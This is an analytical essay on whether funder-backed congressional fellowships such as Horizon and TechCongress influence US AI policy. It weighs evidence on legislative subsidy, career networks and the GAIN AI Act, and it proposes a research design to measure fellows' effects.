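A sponsoring organisation can also get a slanted pool of applicants without screening anyone. *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The movement's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* as a way into "AI safety & policy". People who already worry about catastrophic AI are probably more likely to see these notices. Horizon also recruits elsewhere, for example through Binghamton University's careers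 service, so the effect may be small.

Training could have a similar effect. Zwetsloot says Horizon teaches no policy positions, and Bordelon reported nothing to contradict him. But a course can affect what people think is important even if it never recommends a bill. If most of the guest speakers talked about AI-designed pathogens and few talked about biased hiring software, fellows might arrive in Congress with the same priorities. Nobody has demonstrated this part of the accusation.

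TechCongress, by contrast, looks for applicants with a general interest in technology policy and avoids fellowships about one technology. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it is "a red flag" when applicants say they want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. This approach makes it harder for people with a single cause to use the programme. It also gives the host office more real choice in directing a fellow's work, because a generalist can do whatever the office needs. An office that tells an AI specialist to work on broadband loses most of the benefit of having the specialist.

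Host offices interview candidates and can reject anyone whose views they dislike. This works well for screening opinions that a candidate states openly, but badly for screening judgments about which evidence to trust, because an office that needs an AI expert may have nobody who would notice a one-sided answer.

### Free labour

Even a fellow with no agenda can change what an office does, because the office gets the fellow's work for free. Hall and Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) offers a theory of how this could happen. It tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which would be an odd way to buy votes or change minds. The theory is that lobbyists mainly give these allies free analysis, political intelligence and labour. Legislators care about many issues but don't have the staff time to pursue them all, so help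 with one issue lets them do more about it. Legislators end up acting as if they worked for the lobbyist's group, although they are pursuing their own goals.

How much more an office does on an issue depends on the kind of help it receives. Suppose an office spends 20% of its effort on AI and receives an extra month of AI work with no conditions, which Hall and Deardorff call a simple grant. In their model, the office's total work on AI rises by only a fifth of a month, because it moves some of its own staff to other work it has been neglecting.

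With a matching grant, help rises with the office's own effort, so progress on AI takes less of that effort relative to progress on other issues. If effort is equally productive on every issue, each unit of help adds roughly *s* + *σ*(1 − *s*) units of work on AI, where *s* is the share of effort the office gave AI beforehand and *σ* measures how readily it trades progress on one issue for progress on another. With *s* at 0.2 and *σ* at 0.5, a month of help produces 0.6 months of additional work on AI. With *σ* at 1.5, it produces 1.4 months, because the office takes time away from other issues to use the help. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is usually closer to a matching grant, because a lobbyist can't introduce a bill and someone in the office has to drop other work to help.

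Their theory is about lobbyists, who help only with their own issue. A host office can assign a fellow to anything, which makes a fellowship look more like a simple grant, and to that extent the office's direction weakens the funder's influence. But an office that chooses an AI specialist presumably wants work done on AI. If one aide used to spend a tenth of their time on AI, a full-time AI fellow can free only that tenth for other issues, so at least nine-tenths of the fellow's year is additional work on AI.

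The offices' replies to Politico don't address this effect. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator "is the decider of the policy and the work he pursues", and Blumenthal's said that he makes decisions independently. Both statements could be true even if a senator who had always wanted a licensing bill got it drafted sooner and a lower-priority project had to wait. Hall and Deardorff point out that neither the legislator nor the staff would usually know which project that was.

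They see a benefit in this, since free help lets legislators represent more people on more issues. But legislators get the most help on issues whose supporters can afford to provide it, so representation becomes less equal even though no legislator has done anything wrong. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig draws a harsher conclusion from the same theory. As the journalist Matthew Yglesias summarizes it in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators drift towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests share, so the process is corrupted although "no one is bribed".

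Moore defends fellowships by arguing that offices without experts get a worse subsidy from somewhere else. As an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out a position on a complicated cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". That led him to found TechCongress, and he told Bordelon that fellows' knowledge makes them "firmer checks on special interests". Zwetsloot also says that offices need experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them.

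Companies still offer this kind of help. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. An aide who understands the technology is better able to question what those executives say.

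Moore's argument is a good reason to have experts in Congress, but it doesn't justify every way of paying for them. It fits TechCongress, which has given up corporate money, much better than it fits a cohort partly funded by Microsoft and Google. A Horizon fellow might be very good at resisting the companies' influence and still share Open Philanthropy's priorities. Senator Ron Wyden hosted one of the AAAS fellows, but an aide told Bordelon that the senator wanted Congress to have more money for its own experts, which would reduce the need for fellows.

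Hall and Deardorff's basic model also assumes that legislators already know what they want. Many members had no settled view of AI in 2023, and Hall and Deardorff accept that legislators who have invested little in an issue may be easier to persuade. A fellow who briefs such a member could therefore influence the member's goals as well as the work done to pursue them. Direction by the host office would then give little protection, because the member would be relying on the fellow to help decide what direction to give.

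Knowing who was paying the fellow would at least help the member. Hall and Deardorff think legislators can usually tell what a lobbying group wants, because the group has said so in public. A fellow's funder is easier to miss. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the connection, and he called for "full disclosure". He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly separate foundation. Levine said Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy, and Zwetsloot said it operated independently. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from it. Disclosure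 would let the office and the public take the funder's interests into account, though it would not stop the funder from subsidising the office.

### Networks and later jobs

A fellowship is short, so fellows have to think about their next job while still advising an office. Open Philanthropy funds many of the places where an AI policy expert might work next. By late 2023 it had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and, that year, more than $15 million to RAND for work on AI and biosecurity. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes both came from CSET. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND and, according to the Washington Examiner, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. A fellow who hoped to join this circle might hesitate to tell a senator that the circle's main worry was overblown.

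The fellow would also know whom to call with a question. Horizon offers its fellows mentors and an "extended network" of policy professionals, and the 2026 listing advertised a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed proposal for AI licensing with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document off the public internet because, RAND said, it was not yet final. Bordelon did not report that any fellow received or used the proposal, so the episode is better evidence that people in this network can reach Congress without fellows.

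The hope of a later job can also make a fellow more loyal to the host office. The Washington Examiner reports that many Horizon fellows get job offers from their host offices or elsewhere in government, and it treats this as a way for Horizon's influence to last. But a fellow who wants to stay in an office has good reason to please the member who runs it, and once hired no longer depends on Horizon for a salary. Founders Pledge, in its recommendation to donors, reported that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. It did not separate government jobs from think tank jobs, a distinction that matters a great deal here.

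Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress, but just under a third are able to. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, added that this turnover prevents offices from building their own expertise, so they have to go back to the sponsoring organisations for the next expert.

Nobody has shown that a fellow changed their advice to please a future employer, and it would be very hard to prove. An office could ask its fellow to report job negotiations and keep drafts inside the office. The sponsoring organisation could limit its contact with fellows, as POGO did. But these measures wouldn't stop fellows from asking friends for advice or wondering who might hire them next year, and a supervisor would rarely know when either had affected their work.

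## What is known about the work fellows did

Most of what the public knows about fellows' work comes from short replies that host offices gave to reporters. Bordelon approached six offices and committees that had hosted Horizon fellows for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and only two described particular work. Senator Young's spokesperson said that his biosecurity fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was spending more time on Young's role on a national biotechnology commission. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on chip manufacturing and research with provisions on AI. The committee had since hired that fellow full-time.

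Two other offices described their fellows' supervision but not their tasks. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff. The House Science Committee's fellow worked "under the direction of policy staff" on the committee's AI priorities, which included innovation and American competitiveness. Both answers support Horizon's account of who is in charge. Neither office explained where the fellow's ideas came from or how much supervisors changed the fellow's drafts.

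Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with his plan to license advanced AI. Senator Rounds's office did not reply. Offices often don't disclose who drafts legislation, so their silence isn't an admission, but it leaves the public without information about any role the fellow had in the bill that worried critics most.

Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows, from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, inside the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023. The forum, a meeting of senators, technology executives and AI researchers, was closed to journalists and the public. An aide who handles AI would normally attend such a meeting, and nobody has reported what these two did there.

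Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. Apart from the photographs, his main evidence was an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues" among the things fellows would do. At least some fellows probably did draft legislation, but a job description doesn't show that any of them worked on a particular bill.

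The offices hosting the industry-backed AAAS fellows told Bordelon even less that December. An aide to Senator Wyden said the senator "sets the policy direction of his office's tech work". A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. The other four offices did not answer.

### What the sponsoring organisations report

Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows' subjects included checking AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. He did not say which of these fellows, if any, worked in Congress. He also said that the choice of work is "really up to the fellow and the host organization", which is a weaker claim than Horizon's 2025 statement that the host "entirely" drives the work. An expert who helps choose the work is probably more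 useful to the office, but also has more room to pursue their own priorities.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) gives more detail, listing the office and subjects of each of 15 fellows. AI is among the subjects for nine of them. The subjects vary a lot with the politics of the office. Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, has a fellow working on AI and energy, including permits and power lines. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, has one working on AI regulation, ethics and the future of work. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2025) lists a fellow who served the House Judiciary Committee under Jim Jordan, mainly on its subcommittee for the Constitution and limited government.

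If a sponsoring organisation set the agenda, its fellows' portfolios would probably be more similar. Their variety is therefore modest evidence that host offices direct the work, although fellows also choose offices that suit them, which could explain some of it.

A list of the subjects fellows worked on doesn't show what advice they gave. TechCongress (2026) reports that fellows write letters and memos, do research and staff hearings. Its training includes a workshop on writing memos, which staff use to summarise an issue and recommend what the member should do. A supervisor can assign and edit a memo, but the fellow still decides which evidence goes into the first draft.

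### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The most specific case against Horizon concerns export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists want the United States to keep these chips from China, and the Washington Examiner found Horizon profiles of two fellows who had worked on the subject. One had been "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had worked outside Congress, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, and had studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology.

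Neither assignment is surprising, since the committee and the bureau both routinely deal with export controls. The research on AI and biology is closer to Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophe, but the bureau could have wanted it for its own reasons.

The Examiner also looked at Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was in his office, Banks's staff worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Later, in August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

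According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop the act because the administration wanted American chips to dominate foreign markets. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate still kept the act in the annual defence bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20. The House version did not contain the act, and MeriTalk reported that the final agreement left it out.

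Banks says that the Trump administration nevertheless put the bill's core principles into a January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. His office reports in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that he got a related measure into the Senate's next defence bill in July. The measure would extend for 18 months the ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern. The Commerce Department would also have to certify that sales of less advanced chips would not undermine American supply before licensing them.

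Banks, a senator with a Horizon fellow, promoted a policy that many effective altruists like, but that doesn't show the fellow had anything to do with it. Banks was already a China hawk and had sat on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He defends his chip legislation as a way to win an AI race against that party. An office with those views might well pick a fellow who knew about chips because it already planned to write about chips.

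The bill also doesn't fit well with a fear of human extinction, because it would have helped American companies get more computing power, which could speed up the development of the systems that worry Open Philanthropy. The corporate reaction doesn't suggest a single hidden sponsor either. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), Microsoft supported the bill and Nvidia opposed it. Both companies had helped fund the AAAS fellows, so if one of those fellows had worked on the bill, people could have cited the funders' positions to argue either for or against funder influence.

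Some invented numbers show how little the agreement proves. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the fellow influenced Banks's policy on chips. Suppose also that Banks would have introduced a bill like this 90% of the time with that influence and 80% of the time without it. After seeing the bill, this person should raise the 20% to only about 22%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

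The Examiner did not report that Banks had previously opposed export controls, or that the bill contained an unusual provision the fellow had proposed before arriving. Either fact would have made the evidence much stronger.

Fellows from TechCongress, whose main funders differ from Horizon's, also work on export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff hosted one TechCongress fellow in 2025 and another in 2026, despite the programme's general rule against hosting in consecutive years. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* lists export controls in the new portfolios of two 2025 fellows who became permanent staff, one of them at that committee. Both programmes have also placed fellows with the House select committee on China; Binghamton University's copy of Horizon's call shows this for Horizon. These offices apparently want help with chips regardless of who funds the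 fellows.

Free labour from his fellow could still have helped Banks write the same bill sooner or better, as the theory of legislative subsidy predicts.

### Both parties, and fellows who disagree

Horizon's defenders can point to the Examiner's count of nine Republican and six Democratic placements in Congress. TechCongress says it places equal numbers with each party. Its 2026 list is close to that, with eight fellows placed with Democrats, six with Republicans, and one with the House Appropriations Committee, with no party listed.

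These numbers are good evidence that neither organisation works for one party, but weak evidence about funders' influence, because AI policy doesn't divide neatly by party. Blumenthal developed his licensing plan with Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Banks joined Warren, a Democrat, in taking a written position that satisfied Nvidia's critics. A funder who wanted either policy would want fellows in both parties' offices.

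Disagreement among the fellows is better evidence. The dissenting essays that the Examiner mentioned also argued against overly burdensome AI regulation. But the Examiner did not name the essays or their writers, so readers can't tell how many there were, whether the writers worked in Congress, or whether they wrote the essays before, during or after the fellowship.

Some people who want Horizon to focus on existential risk complain that it doesn't. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the opening commenter warned that many people in AI safety did not realise Horizon's people were unconvinced of the danger. One participant thought Horizon deliberately mixed people who care about existential risk with people who care about technology policy in general. Another believed that some fellows were working against efforts to reduce the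 risk.

These complaints are somewhat credible because they come from people who would probably be pleased if Horizon were secretly advancing their cause. They are also hearsay, since participants mostly cited conversations, including one with a single fellow. The person who started the discussion added that others had reported different experiences. No participant named a fellow who had opposed safety measures in Congress.

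A mix of views among fellows makes it less likely that a funder could push Congress as a whole in one direction, but it doesn't ensure a balance of views within a particular office. If half of the fellows feared an AI catastrophe and half did not, a senator who hosted one from the first half would still hear that fellow's view every day.

### Research on congressional staff

Political scientists have found signs that staff affect what legislators do, though it is hard to separate an aide's influence from an office's choice of aide. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) studied House offices connected by staff who moved between them. Members who had shared important staff this way were more alike in their votes and in their effectiveness as lawmakers than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

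This result would be expected if aides carried habits, contacts and ideas with them, but some of it could also appear if aides moved to offices that resembled their old ones. The researchers tried to account for other similarities between members, but they could not assign aides to offices at random. The result also concerns important permanent staff, who usually have more authority than a one-year fellow.

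In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed about 100 senior aides, asking them to estimate how many of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Many aides were badly wrong. Their estimates tended to lean towards their own opinions, and aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate.

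That supports the worry that an adviser's contacts can affect what an office believes, even if the adviser means to serve the member faithfully. But only about one in ten of the aides the researchers approached took part. Aides also choose which groups to listen to, so the groups may not have caused the errors. The survey measured beliefs about voters, while fellows mostly advise on technology. Both studies make it plausible that a fellow could influence an office, but neither indicates how much.

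### A comparison that could isolate a fellow's effect

An office that looks for an AI fellow is already interested in AI, so comparing offices that host fellows with offices that don't would be misleading. It would be fairer to compare only offices that made an offer to the same fellow, which is often possible because most Horizon fellows get more than one offer.

Researchers could count each office's AI bills, letters and hearing questions in the year before the fellowship and the year during it, then subtract the runner-up's change from the host's. If the host went from four items to ten and the runner-up from four to eight, the estimated effect would be two items, not six, because interest in AI was rising in both offices.

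A fellow with two offers might pick one office because it was about to introduce a major bill, and the comparison would then credit the fellow with work the office had already planned. Horizon could partly solve this by asking fellows who like two offers equally to toss a coin.

This comparison would measure the effect of having a fellow at all. To find out whether the funder's outlook matters, researchers would need to compare offices that were willing to host either a Horizon or a TechCongress fellow and ended up with one of them. Reviewers who did not know which office had which fellow could record how much of the AI work in the offices' bills and letters concerned catastrophic risks and how much concerned present harms. The proportions would be more informative than the totals, because Horizon sends specialists and TechCongress prefers generalists. Even this comparison would be imperfect,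 since Horizon has given TechCongress money and fellows from both programmes attended TechCongress's launch event on Capitol Hill in January 2026.

The sample would also be small, because the Examiner's count of Horizon's congressional placements allows at most 15 pairs of offices. With 15 pairs, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were large, at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the differences between paired offices. TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows, and 130 pairs would lower that threshold to about 0.25. The larger sample would help estimate the general effect of hosting a fellow, but not the effect of Horizon's funders.

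Ideas also spread between offices. If a fellow drafted a bill for one senator and the runner-up co-sponsored it, both offices' counts would rise and the comparison would understate the fellow's effect. Researchers could catch some of these cases by interviewing staff and comparing drafts of a bill, including any from before the fellow arrived. They would need the offices' cooperation, because the public can request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, but not from Congress. They would also need the sponsoring organisations or the fellows to share the record of who made offers to whom.
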